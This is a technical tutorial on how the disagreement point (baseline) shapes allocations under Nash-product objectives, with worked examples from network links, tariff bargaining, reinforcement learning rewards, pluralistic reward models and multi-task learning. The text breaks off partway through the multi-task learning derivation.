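# Choosing the disagreement point in Nash-product objectives

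## What the disagreement point does in a Nash-product objective

A Nash-product objective is a rule for dividing something among parties who each want more of it, such as the 100 units of capacity on a network link that two users, A and B, share. The designer calculates each party's gain over a baseline, multiplies the gains together and picks the division with the largest product. Economists call the baseline the disagreement point because it originally stood for what the parties would get if they failed to agree. The theory goes back to John Nash's work in the early 1950s (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1990, *Bargaining and markets*). Designers have since used the rule in network engineering, machine learning and proposals for AI systems that act for many people.

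*Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is for one party. Its zero and unit are arbitrary unless the designer fixes them. In the link example, the designer fixes both by setting each user's utility equal to the units it receives. The *feasible set* contains every combination of utilities that the parties could jointly reach. For the link, this is every pair of non-negative numbers that add up to at most 100. The *Pareto frontier* consists of the feasible outcomes at which no party can gain without another losing. For the link, it contains every split that uses all 100 units, including both 50/50 and 90/10.

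The disagreement point, written d, is a list of utilities, one per party, from which the designer counts gains. Suppose that without a deal A would still have 20 units and B would have nothing. Then d = (20, 0). Once each user has received its disagreement utility, 80 units remain to share, and these 80 are the *surplus*. The *Nash product* is

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

with one more factor for each further party. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the feasible outcome with the largest Nash product among those that leave nobody below the disagreement point. Most software works with the logarithm instead, and maximizes

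log(u_A − d_A) + log(u_B − d_B)

or, for any number of parties, the sum of log(u_i − d_i). The logarithm rises whenever the product does, so both forms pick the same outcome.

With d = (0, 0), a 50/50 split of the link maximizes the Nash product, which is 2,500. With d = (20, 0), a 60/40 split maximizes it. Each user then gains 40 over the disagreement point, and the product is 1,600.

### Where the product comes from

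Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, did not begin with the product. He asked what settlement two equally skilled and fully informed bargainers should expect, wrote down conditions on the answer, and proved that only one rule meets them. The survey by Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the conditions as four axioms:

- Efficiency: the parties do not settle on an outcome when another feasible one would be better for them.
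- Symmetry: if the feasible set and the disagreement point look the same from both sides, both parties get the same utility.
- Scale invariance: rewriting a party's utility with a new unit or a new zero, in the feasible set and the disagreement point alike, leaves the actual outcome as it was.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would choose some outcome from a large set, they also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it, given the same disagreement point.

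(Nash's own paper numbers only three of these as assumptions about the solution. Scale invariance comes in earlier, with the remark that au + b, for any positive a, describes a person's preferences just as well as u does.)

The disagreement point enters Nash's proof in the first step, where he chooses utility scales on which "no cooperation" has the value zero for both parties. He then rescales the utilities so that the point with the largest product is at (1, 1). No feasible point can now have utilities that sum to more than 2. If one did, a lottery between that point and (1, 1), weighted heavily enough towards (1, 1), would have a product above 1, contradicting the choice of (1, 1) as the maximum. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose edge runs along the line u_A + u_B = 2. Efficiency and symmetry make (1, 1) the only possible solution in that larger set,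 and by independence it must also be the solution of the original set.

Nash's four axioms do not determine the disagreement point d, which he takes as given from the start. That is reasonable enough in a theory of negotiation, because an observer can in principle find out what happens when a negotiation fails. A designer is in a different position. Kıbrıs distinguishes reading a bargaining rule as a description of how negotiators will settle from reading it as a prescription, like one an arbitrator hands down. A wrong d is a factual mistake in a description, but for a prescription there may be no fact that makes d right or wrong, so the designer has to argue for the chosen value.

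The disagreement point matters a good deal because the theory has few other places to put facts about the parties. Two negotiations with the same feasible set and the same disagreement point count as the same problem, however different they are physically (Kıbrıs notes that critics have objected to this). If A paid for the link, or B runs a hospital on it, the allocation will reflect this only if the designer includes it in the utilities, the disagreement point, or some extra weight or constraint.

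### Why units drop out and baselines do not

Suppose the link's operator starts recording A's traffic in tenths of a unit, so that half the link counts as 500 for A and 50 for B. A's disagreement utility, measured in the same tenths, grows tenfold too. Every Nash product is then ten times as large, so the same split still has the largest product. In the logarithmic form, the change adds log 10 to the score of every outcome.

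Now suppose the operator goes back to whole units and raises A's baseline from 0 to 20 without changing A's utility. A's factor changes from u_A to u_A − 20, which is not a constant multiple of u_A. It shrinks by 20 percent when A gets everything, by 40 percent at the even split and by 80 percent when A gets 25. This changes the ranking of outcomes, because 50/50 scored higher than 60/40 before (2,500 to 2,400), but 60/40 now scores higher (1,600 to 1,500).

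Adding 20 to both A's utility and A's baseline would have changed nothing, since only the difference enters the product. Scale invariance covers a shift in utility only when the baseline shifts with it. A designer can easily break this pairing by accident, because maximizing the plain product of utilities in effect sets d to zero on whatever scale the utilities happen to have. Say a satisfaction survey scores A at 20 plus the units A receives, and B at just the units B receives. The plain product, (x + 20)(100 − x), peaks at x = 40, so A ends up with 40 units and B with 60. A gets 10 fewer units than if A's baseline of 20 had been subtracted, only because of where the survey puts its zero, which nobody chose with the split in mind.

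With a sum of utilities, by contrast, doubling A's utility makes it best to give A the whole link, while adding 20 to A's utility leaves the best split unchanged. Kıbrıs points out that the utilitarian rule, which maximizes this sum, does not depend on d. A designer who switches from a sum to a product therefore no longer has to compare units across people, but does have to choose a zero for each of them.

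Changing the units of a party's utility doesn't change the Nash solution, but transforming the utility nonlinearly can. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff t between 0 and 1. The Union's payoff is 1 − t, the candidate's is t, and both get zero if talks fail. The Nash solution is a tariff of 1/2, and doubling the Union's payoff doesn't change it. Replacing the candidate's payoff with the square root of t, which makes the candidate more risk-averse, lowers the tariff to 1/3.

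### What the baseline does to the allocation

The disagreement point has two effects. The more obvious one is to rule out every outcome that gives any party less than their disagreement payoff. In a negotiation, an agreement needs everyone's consent, and any party can bring about the disagreement outcome alone by refusing, so nobody would accept less. With d = (20, 0), this excludes the splits that give A fewer than 20 units.

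The objective has to state the exclusion explicitly, because the product alone does not enforce it. With d = (45, 45), the right answer is 50/50, with a product of 5 × 5 = 25. But giving both users nothing yields (−45) × (−45) = 2,025, so a program that maximized the product without the restriction would leave the link empty. The logarithmic form enforces the exclusion because negative numbers have no real logarithm. Neither form helps if no feasible outcome meets the baselines, as with d = (60, 60), which is why the standard theory assumes that some feasible outcome beats the disagreement point for everyone.

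The disagreement point also affects how much each further unit counts. The slope of log(u_i − d_i) is 1/(u_i − d_i), so a unit counts for more when it goes to a party that has gained little so far. At the even split with d = (20, 0), A has gained 30 and B has gained 50. Moving one unit from B to A adds about 1/30 to the sum of the logs and subtracts about 1/50, so further transfers raise the sum until the gains are equal at 60/40. A gets more because A would do better if the deal fell through, which may surprise a reader who expects a fairness rule to favor the worse off.

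Weights can produce the same numbers. If the designer drops the symmetry axiom, the product can carry exponents, which Kıbrıs interprets as the bargaining power of each party. Exponents of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, with a baseline of zero, also give 60/40 on the link. If the link grows to 200 units, the weights give 120/80 because they divide the whole capacity in proportion, while the baseline of (20, 0) gives 110/90 because A receives 20 units first and the rest is split equally.

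How much a change in d moves the solution depends on the shape of the frontier. Nash illustrates his solution with two men, Bill and Jack, who barter objects without money. Each man's baseline is the utility of what he already owns, 12 for Bill and 6 for Jack. In the solution, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, which raises their utilities by 12 and 5, to 24 and 11. Setting both baselines to zero gives the same distribution of objects. Indivisible goods give the frontier corners, and the solution can stay at a corner even when the baseline changes considerably. On the link, the frontier is a straight line with no corners between its ends, so any shift in one user's baseline changes the split.

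### The rival rules need a baseline too

The two best-known alternatives to the Nash product, the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions, also require choosing a disagreement point d. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the efficient outcome at which every party gets the same fraction of the largest gain over d it could have without leaving anyone else below d. The egalitarian solution is the best feasible outcome at which all parties have equal gains over d.

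Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived their solution as Nash had, from four axioms that only one solution satisfies. They kept three of Nash's axioms and replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with the requirement that a party never lose when the feasible set expands without changing the other parties' best possible payoffs. The egalitarian solution gives up scale invariance, so it depends on the units in which payoffs are measured. When Kıbrıs doubles the Union's payoff in the tariff example, the egalitarian tariff rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

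On the link, all three rules give a 50/50 split when d = (0, 0) and a 60/40 split when d = (20, 0). The choice of rule doesn't affect the allocation in either case, but raising A's baseline from 0 to 20 gives A ten more units of traffic.

### The order of decisions

Before choosing d, a designer should determine whether failure is possible. In the tariff example it is, because the old tariff can stay and the country can decline to join. Even then, "failure" can be ambiguous, since talks that drag on and talks that collapse may leave the parties with quite different utilities. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, study two models of bargaining by alternating offers, one in which impatience pushes the parties to settle and one in which they fear that talks will break down. As that pressure becomes negligible, both models approach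 the Nash solution, but only "with the proper disagreement point chosen". Sometimes failure is impossible, as when an operator will divide the link whether or not the users like the result. For problems with no disagreement outcome, Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, extends Nash's axioms so that they determine the reference point together with the solution.

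If the disagreement point describes what would actually happen if bargaining failed, it matters who can influence that outcome. Nash confined his 1950 paper to situations in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) also covers situations where threats play a role, so a party may choose its fallback action for its effect on the bargain. A disagreement point that results from such actions is called a *threat point*, though some authors use the term for any disagreement point.

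A promised level can enter the objective as a baseline or as a constraint. Suppose A holds a contract for at least 20 units. If the designer subtracts the 20 as a baseline, A gets 60. If the designer keeps the baseline at zero and requires that A receive at least 20, the even split already meets the requirement and A gets 50. Economists have often subtracted outside options, meaning what a party could get by leaving and dealing elsewhere, as baselines without much thought. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, call this practice naive, and both their analysis and their experiment favour the view that an outside option matters only when the party would otherwise use it.

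Finally, a party that reports its own baseline can gain by overstating it. On the link, each unit that A adds to its claimed baseline brings A half a unit of capacity, so a user with no fallback who claims 20 and is believed gets 60 instead of 50. Parties can also gain by misreporting their utilities. In a version of the tariff example where each side declares its own payoff function, Kıbrıs finds that both do best by declaring themselves risk-neutral, whatever their true attitude to risk. A designer who takes baselines from the parties therefore needs some way to check them, or a rule under which a false claim brings no gain.

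## How much the allocation moves when the disagreement point moves

When two users split a link, raising A's baseline by one unit increases A's share of the capacity by half a unit. That rate depends on the number of parties and the shape of the Pareto frontier. It rises to nine tenths with ten users, and on a curved frontier it can fall to a quarter or zero.

### Dividing a fixed amount

Suppose N parties share an amount C, and each party's utility is the amount x_i it receives. The designer maximizes the sum of log(x_i − d_i) over all the ways of dividing C. As with two users, transfers between parties raise the sum until every party has the same gain. If D is the sum of all the baselines, the gains add up to the surplus, C − D. Each party therefore gains (C − D)/N and receives

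x_i = d_i + (C − D)/N

When party i's baseline goes up by one unit, the first term goes up by one and the surplus goes down by one. Party i would have received 1/N of that unit of surplus anyway, so its allocation rises by 1 − 1/N. Every other party loses 1/N. With C = 100, this is what happens when one party's baseline rises from 0 to 20 and the others stay at 0:

| Number of parties | Everyone's allocation before | Allocation of the party with the baseline of 20 | Allocation of each other party |
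|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| 5 | 20 | 36 | 16 |
| 10 | 10 | 28 | 8 |
| 100 | 1 | 20.8 | 0.8 |

With the same baseline, a party gets 1.5 times as much as the other party in a group of two, but 3.5 times as much as each other party in a group of ten.

Rearranging the formula gives x_i = C/N + (d_i − the average baseline). In other words, a party receives an equal share plus whatever its baseline has over the average. An error that inflates all the baselines by five units therefore does no harm. An error that inflates only one of ten baselines by five units gives that party 4.5 units too many. (The formula needs D to be less than C, and it can fail when baselines are so far below zero that it would give someone a negative amount.)

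False claims are also more tempting and harder to police in large groups. In a group of 100, a party that overstates its baseline by one unit gains 0.99 units, while each of the other 99 loses only 0.01 units and has little reason to object.

If the designer gives the parties weights w_i that add up to 1, as exponents in the product, the surplus splits in proportion to the weights:

x_i = d_i + w_i (C − D)

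With weights, each extra unit of baseline raises party i's allocation by 1 − w_i units, so a party with more weight gains less from it. If A has weight 0.6 and B has weight 0.4, the split is 60/40 when both baselines are zero. Raising only A's baseline to 20 moves the split to 68/32, a gain of 8 for A. Raising only B's baseline to 20 moves it to 48/52, a gain of 12 for B.

In Anbarci and Feltovich's (2013) *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, subjects bargained with changing opponents over a known sum of money. The experimenters drew unequal disagreement payoffs at random and told both sides what they were. Subjects responded about half as much as theory predicts to both their own and their opponent's disagreement payoffs. Anbarci and Feltovich show that expected-utility models cannot explain this weak response, even with risk aversion, but a simple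 model in which people care about each other's payoffs can. A designer who wants the objective to imitate human settlements should therefore expect it to depend too much on the disagreement point. The experiment is weaker evidence about which division is fair, though it suggests that many people would find the full response excessive.

### Curved frontiers

The half-unit rate for two parties applies to a straight frontier, where B gives up the same amount of utility for each unit A gains. On many frontiers, B gives up more per unit as A gets more. For example, on the quarter circle x² + y² = 1, where x is A's utility and y is B's, the Nash solution with both baselines at zero is x = y = 0.707. If A's baseline rises to 0.5, the designer maximizes (x − 0.5)y. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2x² − 0.5x − 1 = 0, so x = 0.843 and y = 0.538. Raising A's baseline by 0.5 therefore increases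 A's utility by about 0.136, compared with 0.25 on the straight line tangent to the circle at the starting point.

For any smooth frontier y = f(x), differentiating the condition for the maximum gives the rate at which A's utility rises with A's baseline:

1 / (2 + k), where k = (x − d_A) × f''(x) / f'(x)

The number k measures curvature as the percentage by which the frontier gets steeper when A's gain grows by one percent. A straight frontier has k = 0, so the rate is one half. At the starting point on the quarter circle, k is 2, so the rate is a quarter. Engwerda and Douven (2005), in *On the Sensitivity Matrix of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, derive the corresponding table of rates for any number of parties and show that the frontier alone determines it.

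If the frontier has a corner, the allocation can stay the same when a baseline changes. Suppose the frontier runs in straight lines from (0, 100) to (75, 75) to (100, 0). With zero baselines, the solution is the corner at (75, 75), and it stays there as A's baseline rises to 50. After that, A gains half a unit for each further unit of baseline, as on any straight frontier.

Curvature dampens the response in utility, but the physical allocation can still move a lot. In the version of Kıbrıs's tariff negotiation where both sides have square-root payoffs, the Union gets √(1 − t) and the candidate gets √t. The squares of these payoffs add up to 1, so the frontier is the quarter circle above. Raising the candidate's disagreement payoff from 0 to 0.5 raises its agreed payoff from 0.707 to 0.843 and the tariff from 0.5 to 0.711. A disagreement payoff of 0.5 is equivalent to a tariff of 0.25. If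 both sides had linear payoffs, a fallback equivalent to that tariff would raise the agreed tariff only to 0.625. The tariff moves further with square-root payoffs because a tariff of 0.25 already gives the candidate half of its maximum payoff, which outweighs the dampening. A designer should therefore measure sensitivity in the units that people will receive.

Moving the disagreement point can also make the choice of rule matter. All three rules from the previous section give 60/40 on the link when A's baseline is 20, but they differ on the quarter circle when A's baseline is 0.5. There, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 0.826, the Nash solution 0.843 and the egalitarian solution 0.911.

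### Baselines that give the same answer

Many different baselines lead to the same solution. For two parties and a smooth frontier, the condition for the maximum is

(y − d_B) / (x − d_A) = −f'(x)

The left side is the slope of the line from the disagreement point to the solution, and the right side is the negative of the frontier's slope at the solution. So every disagreement point on that line below the solution gives the same solution.

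The link's frontier has a slope of −1, so these lines have a slope of 1. The disagreement points (20, 0), (30, 10) and (50, 30) all give 60/40, because only the difference between the two baselines matters. On the quarter circle, the frontier has a slope of about −1.57 at (0.843, 0.538), so the line of disagreement points that give this solution has a slope of about 1.57. At a corner, where the frontier has no single slope, a wedge of disagreement points gives the same solution. In the example with the corner at (75, 75), the wedge contains every point below the corner whose line to the corner has a slope between 1/3 and 3.

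With more parties the line has one direction for each solution. De Clippel (2004), in *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, uses a lemma from John Harsanyi that makes this exact. An outcome is the Nash solution if and only if everyone gains from it and there are positive weights, one per party, such that the outcome has the largest weighted sum of utilities in the feasible set and all the parties' weighted gains are equal. So for some rescaling of the utilities, the Nash solution maximizes the sum of utilities and also equalizes the gains. The weights describe the tilt of the frontier at the solution. Keeping them fixed, the designer can subtract the same weighted amount from everyone's utility at the solution, and each amount gives another disagreement point with the same solution. (Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, discusses such sets of disagreement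 points under the name "inverse sets".)

If two estimates of what would happen without a deal lie on the same line, the designer does not have to decide between them. The solution's sensitivity to further changes still depends on the position along the line, because k grows with A's gain. On the quarter circle, the disagreement points (0.6, 0.6), (0, 0) and (−10, −10) all give each party a utility of 0.707. A's utility rises at a rate of 0.43 per unit increase in A's baseline at the first point, 0.25 at the second and 0.03 at the third.

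### Lowering every baseline at once

The low rate at (−10, −10) comes from a general fact: as everyone's baseline falls, the Nash product turns into the plain sum of utilities. For two parties this takes one line of algebra. If both baselines drop from 0 to −c, the product becomes

(u_A + c)(u_B + c) = u_A u_B + c(u_A + u_B) + c²

The last term is the same for every outcome, so it cannot affect the choice. The other terms are the original product plus c times the sum, and as c grows, the sum increasingly determines the choice. Taking logarithms shows the same result for more parties, because log(u_i + c) is close to log c + u_i/c when c is large.

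Suppose a designer has to choose between an option that gives two parties utilities of (1, 9) and one that gives them (4, 5). (The numbers could equally be the scores that two worldviews give to two policies.) With both baselines at zero, (4, 5) has the larger Nash product, 20 against 9. With both baselines at −c, the products are c² + 9c + 20 for (4, 5) and c² + 10c + 9 for (1, 9). These are equal at c = 11, and for any larger c the designer would choose (1, 9).

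On the link, lowering both baselines by the same amount doesn't change the allocation, because every split that uses all the capacity carries the same total traffic. Suppose instead that B has better equipment and gets two units of useful traffic from each unit of capacity, while A gets one. The plain Nash product still gives each user half the capacity, because doubling B's traffic doubles the product for every split. With both baselines at −c, the product is (x + c)(200 − 2x + c), where x is A's capacity, and it is largest at x = 50 − c/4. A gets 25 units of capacity when c is 100 and none when c reaches 200.

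Designers can make this change without noticing. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so a programmer may write log(1 + u) in place of log(u), which puts every baseline at −1. If the program counts traffic in single units, from 0 to 100 for A, the effect is negligible and A gets 49.75 units. If it counts traffic as a fraction of the link, the same code gives A 25 units. Changing units leaves the allocation the same only if the baseline is converted along with the utility, and the constant 1 isn't converted.

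As the baselines fall without bound at different rates, maximizing the Nash product approaches maximizing a weighted sum of utilities. If B's baseline falls twice as fast as A's, the sum counts A's utility twice as heavily as B's. A designer who adopts the Nash product to avoid comparing utilities between people then makes that comparison by choosing how far to lower each baseline.

### What the theorems guarantee

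A party never loses when its own disagreement utility rises and nothing else changes, whatever the curvature of the frontier. Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, showed this for the best-known bargaining solutions. Bossert (1994), in *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution*, lists these as the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions. Bossert assumes, as is usual in this literature, that the feasible set is closed and convex, parties can throw utility away, total utility has an upper limit, and some outcome is better for everyone than disagreement.

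Under the Nash solution, raising A's baseline never leaves A with less. The higher baseline shrinks A's factor in the product, by a larger percentage in outcomes that give A less. Any outcome that gives A less than the old solution already had a smaller product, so it falls further behind and can't become the new solution.

This argument uses neither convexity nor smoothness, so it also covers a finite list of options. Caputo (2016), in *Intrinsic Comparative Statics Of A Nash Bargaining Solution*, reaches a local version of the result for nonconvex feasible sets whose frontier is given by a smooth function. But the guarantee requires the feasible set to stay the same. If A improves its fallback by spending money the parties could otherwise have shared, A may end up worse off.

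Engwerda and Douven show that at least one other party loses when a party's disagreement utility rises, but with three or more parties another may gain. Suppose A and B watch the same broadcast over the link, so each unit of capacity given to it serves both, and C uses the rest for its own traffic. With all disagreement utilities at zero, the Nash solution gives the broadcast 66.7 units and C 33.3. If A's disagreement utility rises to 20, the broadcast gets 70.6 and C gets 29.4. B gains almost 4 units with no change in its own disagreement utility.

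B can gain even if its baseline falls. With a baseline of 5 for B and zero for the others, the broadcast gets 67.5 units. If B's baseline then drops to zero while A's rises to 20, B's payoff still rises to 70.6. Bossert calls this kind of result a transfer paradox, because bargaining power moves from B to A and B benefits.

The egalitarian solution rules this out. Bossert proves that, for three or more parties, it is the only solution that meets four conditions:

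- The solution changes continuously with the problem.
- Nobody ends up below the disagreement point.
- No other feasible outcome is better for everyone.
- When bargaining power moves from one party to another through the disagreement point, the first does not gain, the second does not lose, and no bystander loses more than the first or gains more than the second.

Under the egalitarian solution, all the other parties therefore lose the same amount when one party's baseline rises. Keeping these losses equal can waste resources. In the broadcast example with A's baseline at 20, the solution allocates 60 units to the broadcast and 40 to C. B may use only 40 of the 60 broadcast units, although B could use the rest without reducing anyone else's share.

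### Axioms about the disagreement point

Nash's axioms include independence of irrelevant alternatives, a long-disputed condition that compares problems with different feasible sets. Peters and van Damme (1991), in *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms*, do without it. Under their main axiom, disagreement point convexity, the feasible set stays fixed and moving the disagreement point part of the way towards the solution should not change the solution. On the link with d = (20, 0), the solution is 60/40. If the operator guarantees both users half of their gains in advance, the disagreement point becomes (40, 20), and the solution should still be 60/40. One motive for the axiom is that the parties may be unsure of the disagreement point and may learn more about it before they settle.

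Both the Nash and egalitarian solutions satisfy disagreement point convexity, and *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) uses a version of it to characterize weighted egalitarian solutions. Peters and van Damme therefore need further axioms to characterize the Nash solution. In de Clippel's summary, these are symmetry, efficiency, scale invariance, continuity in the disagreement point, and a rule that outcomes below the disagreement point do not affect the solution. Their result applies to solutions that pick a single outcome, with any number of parties.

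De Clippel replaces these five with a single axiom, midpoint domination. Suppose a fair lottery picks one party, and the winner chooses its favourite outcome among those that leave nobody else below the disagreement point. Midpoint domination requires the solution to give each party at least its average utility from this lottery. On the link with d = (20, 0), A would choose 100/0 and B would choose 20/80. The average is 60/40, which is the Nash solution. On the quarter circle with d = (0.5, 0), the average is (0.75, 0.433), and the Nash solution gives both parties more.

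Only the Nash solution satisfies both axioms. If a rule picks some outcome, disagreement point convexity requires it to keep picking that outcome as the disagreement point moves towards it. Close to the outcome, a smooth frontier is almost a straight line, and when the frontier is straight, the lottery average lies on it. Midpoint domination then requires the outcome to equal that average. The outcome therefore has equal weighted gains, so by Harsanyi's lemma it is the Nash solution.

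De Clippel's theorem has conditions that designers may fail to meet. The feasible set must be convex, and a party must always be able to give up some utility for another's benefit. For example, the second condition fails when the feasible set is the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0) and the disagreement point is (0, 0), because A cannot give B any more once both have 1. The Nash solution is (1, 1), but an even lottery between each party's best outcome, (2, 0) for A and (1, 1) for B, would give A 1.5 on average, so the Nash solution violates midpoint domination. With three or more parties, the frontier must also be smooth, because de Clippel constructs a three-party problem with corners where a different rule satisfies both axioms.

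### A sensitivity check

The designer can check this with the existing solver. For each party, the designer estimates the lowest and highest plausible disagreement utility, solves the problem at both values while holding the other baselines at their best estimates, and compares the resulting allocations to all parties. In the ten-party example, if one party's baseline is estimated at 20 but could be off by 5 in either direction, that party receives between 23.5 and 32.5 units and each other party receives between 7.5 and 8.5.

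Some runs should move two baselines in opposite directions, because the effects of those errors add. On the two-user link, an error of 5 in one baseline moves the split by 2.5 units. Overestimating A's baseline by 5 and underestimating B's by 5 moves the split by 5 units, while overestimating both by 5 leaves it unchanged.

The designer should test the whole plausible range of baselines, since testing only a small change can miss a jump in the allocation. Suppose the options are (1, 9) and (4, 5). With both baselines at zero, the solution is (4, 5), and it stays there when the second party's baseline rises to 3.6. At about 3.67 the two products are equal, and above that the solution switches to (1, 9), which raises the second party's utility from 5 to 9 and lowers the first party's from 4 to 1.

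Two of the results above can be used to test the code. Raising a party's baseline should never lower that party's utility, and moving the disagreement point halfway to the solution should not change the solution. Both properties hold for finite lists of options as well as for convex sets. If either test fails, the solver may have stopped at a local maximum, the feasible set may have changed along with the baseline, or the code may contain a hidden offset. In the example with B's better equipment, an offset of 100 inside the logarithm gives A 25 units of capacity. Moving the disagreement point halfway to that solution, at (12.5, 75), cuts A to 12.5 units, so the code fails the second test.

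The recorded ranges help the designer decide whether to work next on the baseline or the weights. On the two-user link, if A's baseline is estimated at 20 but could be off by 10 in either direction, A's allocation is between 55 and 65. With the baseline fixed at 20, A's weight would have to vary from about 0.44 to 0.56 to produce the same range. If nobody disputes the weights by that much, measuring the baseline better will narrow the range more than refining the weights.

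## Setting the baseline at zero or at the status quo

A program that maximizes a plain product of utilities measures everyone's gains from zero, even if nobody chose zero as the baseline. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the disagreement point as a fallback that the designer has to specify and usually leaves implicit. Leaving it implicit does little harm when a utility of zero stands for a real outcome, such as receiving no capacity. If zero is only an arbitrary starting point on someone's scale, the program can allocate everything or nothing to one party.

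### Where zero is a real outcome

A designer can test a zero baseline by naming the outcome that scores zero for each party. When parties share a link, that outcome is getting no capacity. When they divide goods, it is getting no goods, and in training a neural network, it can be leaving the network unchanged. People can then debate whether that outcome is the right baseline.

Some of the best-known guarantees of the Nash product depend on such a zero. When goods are divisible, as *Online Nash Welfare Maximization Without Predictions* (2022) points out, maximizing the product gives each of N parties at least 1/N of the utility it would get from owning everything. The proof is short. At the best division, a small move towards any other division cannot raise the sum of the logs, so

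u'_1/u_1 + u'_2/u_2 + … + u'_N/u_N ≤ N

where u_i is party i's utility at the best division and u'_i its utility at the other one. If the other division gives party 1 everything, all the terms except the first are zero, so u_1 is at least u'_1/N.

The step fails if receiving nothing doesn't score zero. In the earlier example where B gets two units of useful traffic from each unit of capacity, zero baselines guarantee A 50 units, half of its maximum. With both baselines at −200, A gets no capacity.

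### Rewards whose zero nobody chose

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, by trying to maximize its total reward, called the return. Suppose an agent works for 100 steps and serves either user A or user B at each step. Each user's reward is 1 when served and 0 otherwise, so if A gets x steps, the returns are x for A and 100 − x for B. With the baseline at zero, the Nash product is x(100 − x), which is largest when each user gets 50 steps.

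Now suppose A's engineer writes A's reward differently, in ways that leave A's ranking of policies exactly as it was:

| A's reward | A's return | Steps that A gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 when served, 0 otherwise | x | 50 |
| The same, plus 0.5 at every step | x + 50 | 25 |
| The same, plus 1 at every step | x + 100 | 0 |
| 0 when served, −1 otherwise | x − 100 | 100 |

An agent that served only A would learn the same behavior from all four versions, but under the Nash product, A gets nothing or everything depending on whether the engineer writes bonuses or penalties. If the agent can end the episode early, a bonus at every step can also change A's own ranking, because it rewards a longer episode. In tasks without a fixed end, designers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ per step, so a constant b at every step adds b/(1 − γ) to the return. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.01 per step adds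 1.

*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the derivative of the product weights each user's reward by one over that user's return. Adding a positive constant to a user's return therefore lowers that user's weight. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that designers need not tune the relative scales of the rewards. They do still need to choose the rewards' zero points.

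With the baseline at zero, negative returns make the product meaningless, because two negative factors multiply to a positive number that grows as both users do worse. This is also why the product favored an empty link when both users fell short of their baselines. If the engineers write both users' rewards as penalties for waiting, a policy that serves nobody has the largest product, so maximizing the product selects that policy.

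The same problem is harder for rewards learned from people's choices, because the data don't determine a zero point. Developers often train language models using a reward model that learns to predict which of two answers a person will pick. In the standard Bradley–Terry–Luce model, the probability of picking an answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding a constant to all of one party's rewards doesn't change it.

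In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) estimate a separate reward function for each party and choose one policy that maximizes the Nash product. They add a constant, C₀, to all rewards to keep every factor positive. They state that different values of C₀ may lead to different best policies and that their guarantees hold only for the value chosen. Their condition on C₀ sets a minimum but no maximum.

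An example of theirs, slightly changed, shows how the baseline can affect which answer wins. Half of the population assigns rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 to answers X, Y and Z, and the other half assigns 0, 0.5 and 1. Y has the largest product, 0.25 against 0, and its lead stays at 0.25 whatever constant is added to the rewards, because its reward is exactly halfway between the other two. If both halves give Y only 0.45, the products with a constant c are (0.45 + c)² for Y and c(1 + c) for X or Z. Y wins while c is below 2.025, and above that the policy picks an answer that half of the population likes least.

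A designer can measure each party's gain by subtracting the utility that party gets from some existing model. Any constant added to the party's utility cancels, so comparisons are enough to calculate the gain. The baseline is then a status quo, and the designer has to justify that choice.

### Constants that keep the logarithm defined

The usual fix for zero or negative utilities is to maximize the sum of log(u + c). Like the log(1 + u) in the previous section, this sets a baseline, and a large c brings the objective close to the plain sum. Sometimes a designer does need a constant. Suppose three users compete for two indivisible slots, and each slot is worth 9 to A, 4 to B and 1 to C. At least one user always gets nothing, so every allocation has a product of zero and they all tie. Adding c to each utility restores a ranking, but the ranking depends on c. The best allocation gives A and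 B one slot each when c is below 7.2 and gives A both slots when c is above 7.2.

*Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (2018) adds such a constant for this reason and calls the result smooth Nash welfare. The goal is an outcome in the *core*, meaning one that no group of agents could improve on with its proportional share of the resources. With suitable constants, searching for a high smooth product finds outcomes approximately in the core for some kinds of constraint. For one general kind, the paper gives an example in which no fixed constant guarantees a good approximation.

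The constant at least needs to be in the same units as each agent's utility. *Approximations for Allocating Indivisible Items with Concave-Additive Valuations* (2021) scales each agent's utility so that its favorite item is worth 1 before adding the constant, and interprets the constant as the agent's initial utility. In the slot example, A's constant becomes 9ω, B's 4ω and C's ω, where ω is a number between 0 and 1. For every ω, giving the slots to two different users beats giving both to one user, and all three pairs of users tie. Scale invariance should produce this tie, since these users differ only in their units.

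### Tasks that bargain over each training step

A neural network that learns several tasks at once has one set of parameters and a separate loss measuring its errors on each task. The gradient of a loss is the direction in parameter space in which that loss rises fastest, so training normally steps the opposite way. When the tasks' gradients conflict, adding them lets the task with the largest gradient dominate.

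*Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) treats the choice of each training step as a Nash bargaining problem between tasks. Its method, Nash-MTL, defines task i's utility as g_i · Δ, where g_i is the gradient of the task's loss and Δ is the update direction, whose length is capped. A small step against Δ lowers the task's loss in proportion to this utility. The disagreement point is zero utility for every task, which corresponds to keeping the current parameters.

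The best update follows in a few steps:

1. A longer step raises every positive utility, so the best Δ has the maximum length.
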